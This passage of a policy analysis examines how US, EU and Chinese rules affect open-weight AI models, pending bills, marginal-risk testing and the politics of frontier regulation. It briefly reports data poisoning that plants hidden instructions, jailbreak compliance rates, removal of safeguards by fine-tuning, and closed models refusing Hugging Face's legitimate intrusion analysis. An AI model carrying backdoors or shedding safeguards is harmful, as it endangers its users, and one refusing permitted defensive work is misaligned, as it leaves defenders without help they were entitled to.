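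Press accounts differed on whose open models were exempt. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, said the exemption was for US companies. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, reported that officials had told American companies their Chinese rivals' open models would not face testing.

The two accounts are compatible if the definition that Axios reported is accurate. That definition covers only closed models, wherever they come from, so an open model is exempt whether Nvidia or Moonshot made it. The difference between the accounts matters little in practice, because Chinese laboratories had no reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models.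 He described restrictions on their use in the United States, which officials were still negotiating, as a separate fight.

The exemption might even favour open models, since only closed developers are asked to delay release, but the effect is probably small because the programme is voluntary. It may also be temporary. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open models.

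The Biden administration had made a similar choice in its short-lived export rule of January 2025, which did not control published weights. The rule applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it exempted closed models less capable than the best open one. Each release of a stronger open model would therefore have meant that fewer closed models needed an export licence.

### China's rules

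China regulates AI services more strictly than the United States does, yet its companies lead in open weights. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in China. A company that offers a chatbot there must keep the chatbot's answers in line with "core socialist values" and complete any required registration and security assessment. The rules don't cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public.

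Alibaba can therefore publish a model for the rest of the world without the regulator's permission to operate a service. But the large developers also run chatbots in China, so they have to satisfy the censors anyway, and training a separate uncensored model for export would cost more. The Manhattan Institute cites tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. DeepSeek's models did this in English and when run from downloaded weights.

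Chinese regulation has therefore influenced what open models contain without stopping companies from publishing them. People who modify the models can remove some of the censorship. In early 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre.

The rules may also have kept foreign open models out of China. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies offering public AI services were supposed to build only on foundation models registered with the government. This favoured Chinese models over Llama, so it restricted one open developer but may have helped others.

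### Open releases since the rules began

The longest record of open releases comes from Hugging Face. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads from June 2020 to August 2025, when the EU duties began. Over that period, the average size of a downloaded model grew 17-fold, and American industry lost much of its share of downloads to Chinese companies and to developers outside the large firms. In 2025, models with open weights but undisclosed training data overtook truly open-source ones for the first time.

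These changes happened before the main EU and American rules applied, so the rules can't easily explain America's loss of ground. Companies might have reacted early to laws they expected, but fear of European regulation would not explain why Chinese companies published more.

Later figures show no collapse of open models. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese models received 41% of downloads on Hugging Face and American models 36.5%, according to Hugging Face data reported by the Manhattan Institute. In almost every month of 2026, the largest new Chinese open model had more parameters than the largest new American one. On OpenRouter, which sends developers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models' share of text rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to peaks of nearly 30% in 2025.

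American companies also kept releasing open models. OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019, three days after the EU duties began. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in July 2026, unsettled investors who had counted on a lasting American lead.

Download counts are an imperfect measure, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly and a small old model can be downloaded more often than a powerful new one. The number of models is even less informative, because most are minor modifications of others. These figures are enough to reject the claim that open development has ended, but we can't tell from them whether there would have been more releases without regulation.

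Comparing countries doesn't settle that question either. China has strict rules and publishes the most widely downloaded models, while the United States has no federal AI law and has fallen behind in downloads. But Chinese companies have other reasons to publish, since foreign customers who wouldn't trust a server in China can run the weights on their own hardware. The Manhattan Institute attributes China's position partly to state subsidies and other policies, and adds that China draws heavily on American work. Europe publishes few large models, but it also published few before the Act. Stanford's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe.

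The European evidence is especially limited because enforcement is recent. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers in August 2026, and no fine was public by October. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If the Commission interprets the rules strictly, companies may become more cautious.

### Models that exclude Europeans

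Hugging Face lists models whose licences exclude certain regions, but it has no record of models that were never released. In September 2024, Meta published Llama 3.2 but didn't license the models that could interpret images to people and companies based in the EU. It did the same with Llama 4 in April 2025. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has published several of its Hunyuan models under licences that don't apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

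Anyone in Europe could still download copies, since nobody checks where the files go. But a company that used them would be breaking the licence, so the restriction mattered most to businesses that are careful about legal compliance. It did not affect users outside the excluded regions.

These cases support the weaker claim that regulation can reduce access to open models. In 2024, Meta blamed the "unpredictable" European regulatory environment, but its main dispute at the time was over whether data protection law let it train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The AI Act's duties for model developers didn't take effect until a year later. Tencent's exclusion also covered two places outside the EU, so the Act can't have been its only concern.

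Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly excludes the EU market can avoid the Act's duties. If another company then builds the model into a product for Europeans, that company becomes responsible for the model. A foreign developer that earns little in Europe therefore gives up little revenue by excluding it, and the cost of compliance passes to European start-ups that use the model.

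Small developers inside the EU have no such option. The clearest evidence of what they can manage is Apertus, a model published in September 2025 by two Swiss federal universities and Switzerland's national supercomputing centre. They released the weights, code and training data, respected website owners' requests not to use their content, and designed the documentation to meet the AI Act. A public institution can therefore publish a large open model within the rules. But they had many staff and one of Europe's fastest supercomputers. Volunteers building a model of the same size without a lawyer might have much more difficulty with the copyright policy.

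### What Mistral and Aleph Alpha did

In 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, two European developers, Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, warned that rules on general-purpose models would hurt them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and owned shares in it, said the Act could kill the company. Both firms wanted the law to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models.

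Mistral survived, and its choices since then haven't closely followed the law's progress. In February 2024, long before any duties applied, it launched its first Large model as a closed product and announced a partnership with Microsoft. That July it published the weights of Large 2, but only for research and other non-commercial use. In July 2025, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other business leaders in asking the EU to delay the Act by two years. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice the same month.

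Mistral then published Large 3 in December 2025 under Apache 2.0, a licence that allows commercial use and redistribution. This made its flagship more open than it had been before the duties began four months earlier. Large 3 uses 41 billion parameters per token, so by the formula above it would need more than 40 trillion training tokens to cross 10^25 operations. Mistral followed it with Large 4 in October 2026. The company kept some other models closed, including Medium 3, which it launched in May 2025.

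The original warning concerned drafts that lacked some of the final Act's concessions, so Mistral's survival doesn't show that the warning was baseless. A stricter law might have done more damage. Mistral also has an advantage that most developers lack, since European governments and companies want an alternative to American suppliers.

Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build the largest models in 2024 and turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, gave a commercial reason, telling Bloomberg that simply having a European language model wasn't enough of a business. American companies with far more money were already giving away comparable models. Aleph Alpha had published the weights of a small model, Pharia-1, for research and education that August, and it later signed the code of practice.

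### Why Meta closed its best model and then opened another

Meta was the most prominent American supporter of open weights until April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark as a closed model. People who expect regulation to end open-source AI might cite that decision. In August Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer, which people who credit the White House's exemption might cite.

Regulation is a poor explanation for the first. No law that applied to Meta in April set much lighter requirements for closed models than for open ones. SB 53 required the same reports for both. In the EU, developers had the same duties for open and closed models above the threshold, and Meta's usual licence didn't qualify for the exemption for open models below it. Meta may still have worried about future laws or about lawsuits after a disaster.

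Meta's business had changed more than the law had. In July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that selling access to AI models wasn't Meta's business model, so it would lose little revenue by publishing them. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta depends on Apple's phones. A year later, after Llama 4's disappointing reception, he spent heavily to hire researchers for a new laboratory and wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He gave safety as the reason, but a company also loses more by letting competitors copy a more expensive model, and Chinese companies had already used Llama as a base for their own models.

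The timing of Muse Glimmer's release is more suggestive of an effect. Meta published it within days of the White House briefings, as the company SmarterX noted. Meta could not have trained the model in a week, but it could have decided in that time whether to publish a finished one. Even so, the framework was voluntary, and Meta could have published the weights without an exemption.

Companies with very different legal duties also commonly publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. Google sells access to Gemini and publishes Gemma, and OpenAI does the same with GPT-5 and gpt-oss. Alibaba, under Chinese rules, has published most of its Qwen models but not Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025.

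## Which proposals would restrict the most capable open models, and would that work?

Several of the leading American proposals in early December 2026 would let officials stop the release of a particular model they judged dangerous, but none would ban open release outright. Some people in Washington also want to restrict the use of Chinese open models. Limits on American developers alone would probably delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, and these are not far behind the best closed ones.

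| Proposal | Effect on open release | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senate negotiators' plan | Conditional: the government could block a model it judged unsafe | Talks stalled in September without a published text |
| FRONTIER Act | Conditional above 10^26 operations: a report first, and an emergency order could stop a release | In a House committee, with a rewrite under way |
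| AI Kill Switch Act | Leaves it alone as written, but officials could widen the coverage | In a House committee |
| Amodei's mandatory reviews | Conditional on a government review | A public call, not a bill |
| El-Sayed's AI safety agency | Conditional: the agency could block releases | A campaign plan |
| Curbs on Chinese open models | Would limit use in the United States, not release in China | Under discussion |

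The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on 2 December, as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). Bills that the present Congress doesn't pass before it ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### What the bills say about weights

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has no exemption for open models. Under the bill, deploying a model includes making it available for "use, modification, copying", so a developer that publishes a model's weights deploys it. If a company first sells access to a model and publishes the weights later, the release counts as a "substantial modification", because the bill's examples include "releasing a model weight of" a model. In both cases, the developer must publish a report on the model and its risks by the time it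 releases the weights.

Smaller developers above the threshold would mainly have to disclose information. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. The verifier couldn't veto a release, but it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

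The secretary could then issue an emergency order, which is the part of the bill that could stop an open release. An order could restrict a model's use through "particular means or channels of access", so the secretary could let a company sell access from its own servers but forbid it to publish the weights. A provisional order could last 45 days, during which no court could suspend it unless the developer argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

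An order would achieve much less once the weights were published. It would cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. A court might apply those words to a website that kept hosting the weights, but they wouldn't apply to someone who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone.

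The bill is unclear about whether a developer can defend a release by pointing to other models. It counts help with a weapon as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available", so a developer could argue that a Chinese open model already gives anyone the same help. But another clause excludes public information only if people can find it in "a source other than a foundation model", which suggests the argument would fail. An American company that wanted to publish a model no more dangerous than Chinese open models would need to know which clause a court would follow.

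The bill might also cover a small team by accident, because the computing that counts towards the threshold includes "the original training run" as well as later fine-tuning. Someone who fine-tuned an open model that took more than 10^26 operations to train might therefore count as a frontier developer and have to publish a report before sharing the result. The EU avoids this by covering only people whose modifications use more than a third of the original computing.

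These clauses may change. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing and thought a floor vote was possible in December. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would restrict open developers less than its name suggests. It covers a company only if it offers a system through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism" and earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. A developer that only gives its weights away has no such revenue, so the bill would not cover it. The bill also exempts anyone who offers a system purely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A covered company would have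 to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", which most naturally means the copies that the company runs itself.

But the bill would let officials change who is covered. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available". It could use this clause to exempt open models or include them. Extending the shutdown duty to downloaded copies would ban open release.

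Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thinks officials are unlikely to stop a real emergency with this power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns that companies might meet the government's standard and then stop competing on safety. In late November the bill was still in committee, though Broadband Breakfast reported that Lieu wanted it passed before January.

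### Plans that have no bill text

Senate negotiators have discussed a broader power than either House bill contains. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the commerce secretary could also send government auditors to test products.

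The plan has no text, so nobody can say how it would treat published weights, but a power to block releases would probably affect open models most. The plan has also lost momentum. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar agreed in late September that no committee would act before the election, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). President Trump had already suggested he wouldn't sign a bill with new AI rules.

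Amodei has called for mandatory government safety reviews of both open and closed models, according to The Straits Times. How much these reviews would restrict open models would depend on whether the reviewer could refuse approval. The White House, by contrast, left open models out of its voluntary testing programme in August. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells closed models and would gain if its open competitors faced delays, but a reviewer checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have the same reason to test both kinds.

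Abdul El-Sayed, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned on a stronger version. His plan calls for an agency that could "inspect labs, block releases, and order a pause", according to Freedom Bunker (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a milder body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate their own industry. The Straits Times reports that companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. Open developers might have reason to worry about that, because the largest AI companies mostly sell closed models and would help judge competitors that give theirs away.

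### Curbs on Chinese open models

Officials who want to restrict Chinese models have two main complaints. The first is that the models may be unsafe to use. The Manhattan Institute cites a 2025 finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a subject such as Tibet. Researchers have shown that 250 poisoned documents in the training data are enough to plant a hidden instruction in a model. There is no public evidence that China has done this, but a user can't easily rule it out by inspecting the weights.

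The second complaint is about how the companies made the models. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia's Blackwell chips and of distilling an American model, which the Manhattan Institute identifies as Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, the government has a case against Moonshot, but a ban on American downloads would be an odd remedy. Moonshot gives the weights away, so the ban would mostly hurt the people who use them.

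The first complaint is a good reason to keep untested models out of power stations and government offices, but a weaker reason to stop a start-up from using one to sort its emails. A general ban would also disrupt a lot of existing use, because models from Chinese laboratories handled more than 45% of weekly traffic on OpenRouter by April 2026. Nearly 200 American start-ups urged Washington not to ban Chinese open models, according to Ofonagoro's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still asking lawmakers to preserve access to open models in December, as Dille reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026).

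In January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 became famous, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill with the broadest ban. It would have prohibited importing AI technology developed in China, with criminal penalties taken from export law. Read literally, it could have made downloading R1 a crime, but Congress didn't pass it.

### Why a government might want limits

Supporters of limits argue that when people are very unsure whether a model is dangerous, it makes sense to wait and learn more before publishing it. If the model turns out to be harmless after a six-month wait, the public has lost six months of use, but the developer can still publish it. Nobody can take back a dangerous model once it has been published.

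Safeguards don't remove this problem, because anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards through further training, as Ladish's group did with Llama 2. Some open models have safeguards that users can easily bypass without any retraining. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's most secure model with common jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards). The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested, according to the Manhattan Institute.

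The abilities that safeguards restrict have also grown. In a 2025 test of practical virology, expert virologists scored an average of 22.1% on questions chosen to match their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. A written test can't show whether someone could do the work in a laboratory, but good troubleshooting advice is one of the things a beginner lacks. In April 2026 Anthropic strictly limited the release of its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic couldn't have limited access this way if it had published the weights.

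The argument for restricting open models applies to a model that could help someone kill many people or damage vital systems. Supporters who want to restrict every capable model need another argument, because most software can help a criminal in some small way.

### What people would lose

Open weights keep prices down because companies that host the same model compete until the price is close to the cost of computing. Customers of a closed model can buy only from its developer and the developer's partners.

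Researchers also need weights for some of their work. To find out how a model stores a fact, or whether a safeguard survives further training, they have to examine and change the numbers inside the model. A closed developer can arrange access for outsiders, but it then decides who may study its product.

The summer's attack on Hugging Face gave supporters of open models a good example of how such models can help defenders. When the company asked leading closed models to help analyse the intrusion, their safeguards blocked the requests. Its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model they could run on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argued afterwards that AI safety requires broad access for every defender. Closed developers could also have solved this particular problem by giving known security teams a version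 with fewer restrictions.

The claim that public scrutiny improves safety is less convincing for model weights than for ordinary software, because a programmer can spot mistakes by reading source code, but nobody can read a trillion numbers that way. Public weights therefore help people test a model much more than inspect it.

Dependence on a few companies is a more serious concern. Freedom Bunker reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone after about 90 minutes' warning, and access returned roughly three weeks later. A business running a downloaded model would have been unaffected. For a hospital in Germany or a bank in Brazil, protection from such cutoffs may be a better reason to want open weights than price.

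### Measuring the added risk

Both sides can agree to judge a release by its marginal risk. Suppose criminals with existing tools would cause 100 serious incidents a year, and a new open model would raise that number to 103. The marginal risk is three incidents a year, and the model's benefits need to outweigh those three.

The Commerce Department used this test in July 2024 and found "not sufficient evidence on the marginal risks" to justify restrictions on weights, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*. It also said it lacked the evidence to conclude that restrictions "will never be appropriate in the future". The department was judging 2024 models, so its finding can't settle what to do about 2026 models.

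OpenAI ran a more direct test in 2025, before it published gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, describes how they tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating a biological threat. For cyberattacks, they trained it to solve "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system.

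The modified models did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk in both fields. Compared with existing open models, gpt-oss only slightly increased what was possible in biology. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish gpt-oss.

This is a better test than checking whether a model refuses bad requests, because it assumes that attackers will remove the safeguards. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and few other developers have the staff and computing power to repeat it. The result also depended on the other models available in August 2025.

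CAISI's tests of DeepSeek measured compliance, and even a model that complies with every request is dangerous only if it has dangerous knowledge. DeepSeek's 94% compliance rate also lowers the marginal risk of the next open model, because a criminal who wants a compliant assistant already has one. A new release would add to the risk if it could do something that existing models can't.

A marginal-risk rule can let danger build up over a long series of releases. If each developer may publish a model that is 5% more dangerous than the best existing open model, ten releases in a row would raise the danger by 63%, although each passed the test. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this because it would not count information from other foundation models, but it would hold American developers to a standard that their Chinese competitors have already ignored. Legislators could instead set an absolute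 limit, such as the ability to guide an untrained person through making a particular class of weapon, and let developers publish anything below it.

### Safeguards that are harder to remove

Developers could release open models more safely if their safeguards survived further training. In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published an early method for training a model to resist attempts to remove its safeguards this way. Other researchers soon found that attackers could often defeat the method by changing the fine-tuning settings.

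O'Brien, Casper and colleagues had more success in 2025 by filtering text about dangerous biology out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, they trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times better than methods that add safeguards to a finished model, and the filtering did no visible harm to the models' other abilities.

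A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, for example by connecting the model to a search engine. The result also may not hold for models a hundred times larger, which might infer the missing facts from the rest of their training data. Filtering works poorly against cyberattacks, too. A developer can leave out papers on making viruses more dangerous, but a model trained without any information about software flaws would be bad at programming. Filtering could therefore make open release safer in biology while leaving the cyber risk almost unchanged.

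### Would one country's limits work?

The value of a national limit depends on how soon someone abroad publishes an equally capable model. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, according to the Manhattan Institute. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models generally lag by about four months. These figures are averages on tests, and developers can train models to do well on tests, so the gap in real use may be wider.

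The figures lead to very different answers for different American models:

- If a company wants to publish a model no better than the best Chinese open one, a ban delays nothing, because people can already download the equivalent.
- If a company wants to publish a closed model that it launched a year ago, a ban again delays little, since open models have probably caught up.
- If a company wants to publish its newest and best model, a ban keeps those abilities out of the public's hands for perhaps four to seven months.

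A limit on American developers is therefore useful mainly in the third case, and the leading American companies already keep their best models closed. The limit would do more if one of those companies decided to release its best models openly, or if open Chinese models fell further behind.

The United States could also slow its open rivals without restricting anybody's right to publish, by guarding its chips and the accounts that give access to its closed models. Kimi K3 is a good example, if Kratsios is right that Moonshot used smuggled American chips and the outputs of an American closed model to build it. Slowing Moonshot this way would not be easy, however, because it also has legal access to computing power. Bloomberg reported that it uses about 20,000 Nvidia chips through an agreement with Alibaba. If each were as fast as an H100 and ran at full speed, they would complete 10^26 operations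 in about 58 days.

The FRONTIER Act would formally cover some foreign companies, since its definition of a frontier developer includes any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". A fine of $1 million a day would worry a company with offices and customers in the United States, but it would be hard to collect from one whose main contact with the country was a model that Americans downloaded for free.

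### Where the two claims meet

A country can't keep a dangerous ability away from everyone on its own if people can download foreign weights. Its government will be tempted either to seek an agreement with other countries or to control what its own citizens download. This temptation connects the claim that regulation ends open-source AI with the claim that it leads to world government. An opponent of both outcomes can fairly say that a domestic ban on open weights would be either useless or the first of several steps.

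Controls on downloads would be intrusive and wouldn't work well. The trillion-parameter Kimi K2 takes about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so it fits on a portable drive. To keep such files out, a government would have to block websites, watch for people who got around the block, and punish possession. Hawley's bill relied on criminal penalties.

A government could more easily control the companies that host models. Running a very large model at a useful speed takes several expensive chips, so most businesses rent the service from someone else. The US government could order American hosts to drop a model without having to search for copies on private computers. Such an order would be effective in a trade dispute because ordinary companies would lose access. It would be bad at stopping an attack, since a foreign intelligence service could run the model on its own chips and a criminal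 group could rent a server abroad.

An international agreement could cover the companies that publish open models. For the next few years, it might need only the United States and China, whose companies publish nearly all the strongest ones. Each government could promise to make its own companies test a model before publishing it, and could check the other's compliance by downloading the models that appear. No higher authority would have to enforce the promise. The agreement would be a treaty or a pair of similar national laws, which is far from a world government. It would also be much less strict than MIRI's draft, which would restrict even the publication of research.

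Beijing might refuse, since open models win Chinese companies foreign customers. But it also has a reason to agree, because a model that can find flaws in American software can find them in Chinese software too. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, plans a bill that would let American laboratories work with Chinese ones on shared tests and verification methods. This cooperation would be a first step towards rules that both governments could accept.

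The agreement would have to include more countries if training became much cheaper, because companies in many other places could then publish dangerous models. Governments trying to prevent every such release would face the problem Matthew Barnett describes for an indefinite pause. They could also eventually decide that prevention had failed and spend the money on defence, as they do with ordinary computer viruses. The pressure towards wider control comes from trying to keep an ability from everyone permanently, so a government that only wants some extra months faces little of it.

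### Between a ban and free release

Testing before release is the mildest of the intermediate options. An independent evaluator would receive the weights, fine-tune them as an attacker would, and compare the result with the best open model available. A month of testing is a short delay compared with the months or years people will use the model. The main cost falls on small developers, unless a public body such as CAISI does the testing for free. A test can also make a model seem safer than it is, because people keep finding ways to make models more capable after release.

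In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months while it watched for misuse. A developer today might sell access first, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them last. The early stages show how people actually use the model, which laboratory tests can't. But the weights can leak once researchers have them. Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week.

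A developer could also wait until defences catch up. Waiting helps most against cyberattacks, because a company can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers have the same tool. The lag already provides some of this time. Anthropic warned about Mythos in April 2026, so on the UK institute's figures an open model of similar skill would have been expected between August and November. That is enough time for a large software company to repair its main products, but a small hospital may take years to install the repairs. Waiting helps less in biology, where the equivalent of a repair might be a new vaccine or better ventilation in public buildings.

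Someone has to decide when the defences are good enough, and companies that agree among themselves to delay may break competition law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered by Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, would exempt companies from that law when they coordinate to reduce AI security risks, including through delay. Companies might also have a commercial motive to delay, because it would postpone cheap competition.

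The Manhattan Institute proposes giving this antitrust exemption, which would let companies work with rivals against theft and distillation, only to those that publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases, which are now occasional and voluntary.

The plan depends on finding models that are good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so advanced that they give away a company's secrets. The institute thinks this range exists but admits it may be narrow. On cyber tasks, the range can be no wider than the lag between open and closed models, so it has shrunk with that lag since 2025. If the Chinese models became dangerous, an American model strong enough to beat them would probably fail the risk evaluation, and the schedule would stop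 when demand for an American alternative was greatest. Congress would also have to withhold the exemption until the companies agreed to the trade, because companies that already had the protection would have little reason to publish anything.

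## How have the two claims shaped the fight over frontier AI rules?

The claim that regulation would end open-source AI has helped change the wording of laws and bills. Texts changed by the claim about world government are harder to find, because most people who use it already opposed treaties and pauses. In the 2026 midterm elections, the groups that spent the most on AI policy fought mainly over whether Congress should override state AI laws.

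| Group | Main argument | Rule it wants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investors and companies that publish or host open models | Restrictions would weaken competition and drive innovation abroad | No early limits on open weights; some also want one light federal law |
| Closed-model laboratories | Advanced models are dangerous enough to need common rules | Anthropic wants mandatory reviews; OpenAI agrees on pacing, but its president has funded opponents of state rules |
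| Safety groups | Voluntary promises aren't enough | Stricter national oversight or, for MIRI, a worldwide halt |
| Trump administration | Global control threatens sovereignty, and delay helps China | Voluntary testing and federal limits on state laws |
| Republicans in Congress | A patchwork of state laws slows American companies | Mostly one national standard |
| Democrats in Congress | Companies shouldn't police themselves | Audits, liability rules and room for states to go further |
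| Trade groups | Open models lower costs across the economy | Continued access to open weights |

Of these groups, only the Trump administration regularly warns about global control of AI, and it usually aims these warnings at international agreements. Fox News used the same theme in September when it interviewed David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump. The captions included "Beware of the global elites" and a line about Bernie Sanders wanting an AI treaty with China, according to SmokingJoe's (2026) forum post *My interview with @IngrahamAngle last night*.

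### The July letter on open weights

The second claim has broader support. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and about two dozen other organisations published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It asked lawmakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", according to CNA's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models*. House members had just proposed a kill switch for AI systems, and the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270 organisations as signatories, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

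The letter contains only the weak form of the claim. Its signatories objected to sweeping restrictions but didn't say that any regulation would end open development, and they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" (reprinted in IT-Online, *Tech leaders clash over open source AI*, 2026).

Eleven days later, the White House briefed companies on a voluntary testing programme that exempted open models. The letter may have contributed to the exemption, but the administration had already endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, so it might have exempted them anyway.

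### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate globally, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". In July, Musk had given the open-weights letter his "full support", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, so he evidently saw no conflict between open models and slower frontier development.

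Sacks answered Amodei and Altman the next day. He is an investor who co-hosts the All-In podcast and was Trump's AI and crypto czar until spring 2026. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," he wrote in a post that Townhall (2026) reprints. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frighten them.

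He told them to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability and for a suspension of antitrust law, which he said would let them "form a cartel". He also questioned the independence of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He wrote that if the companies wouldn't slow down without new rules, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

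Sacks is right that neither company needs a law to delay a model. But a company that slows down alone may give the lead to a rival, which is a reason to coordinate. Sacks wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence "is for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust law may forbid two competitors from agreeing not to make a product, so following his advice could require the exemption he told them to stop requesting.

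His argument about China causes a similar problem. He said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the Chinese would "race ahead" if American companies paused all development, but they could do so whether the pause was voluntary or compulsory. His position is more consistent if he meant only a brief, partial slowdown, and he did tell CBS News that he wanted to "proceed safely" and not stop.

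Sacks wants product liability and market pressure to discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). But holding developers liable for what strangers do with published weights might deter open release more than a quick approval test would.

Vance, by contrast, objected to one-world governance and didn't think capture was the motive. The two men rejected the same proposal for different reasons, so the administration's opposition probably didn't depend on either argument alone.

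### A forecast of national tyranny

In November Sacks predicted an oppressive national government, not a world government. On the All-In episode released four days after the midterms, he said it was "100%" that Democrats would make a major push for AI legislation, according to Freedom Bunker. He expected them to create a federal department of AI whose approval frontier models would need. Its officials would withhold approval until developers dealt with their concerns about "disinformation and misinformation", and the country would become "a surveillance and censorship state that's turbocharged by superintelligence". His "100%" referred to the push for legislation, which is a much safer prediction than the censorship.

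The forecast resembles the early part of Thiel's argument, in which frightened people accept a powerful authority. But it doesn't require the American and Chinese governments to obey a common ruler, because Congress can create a department without any other country's consent. China's rules for chatbots also show that a government can combine approval with political censorship.

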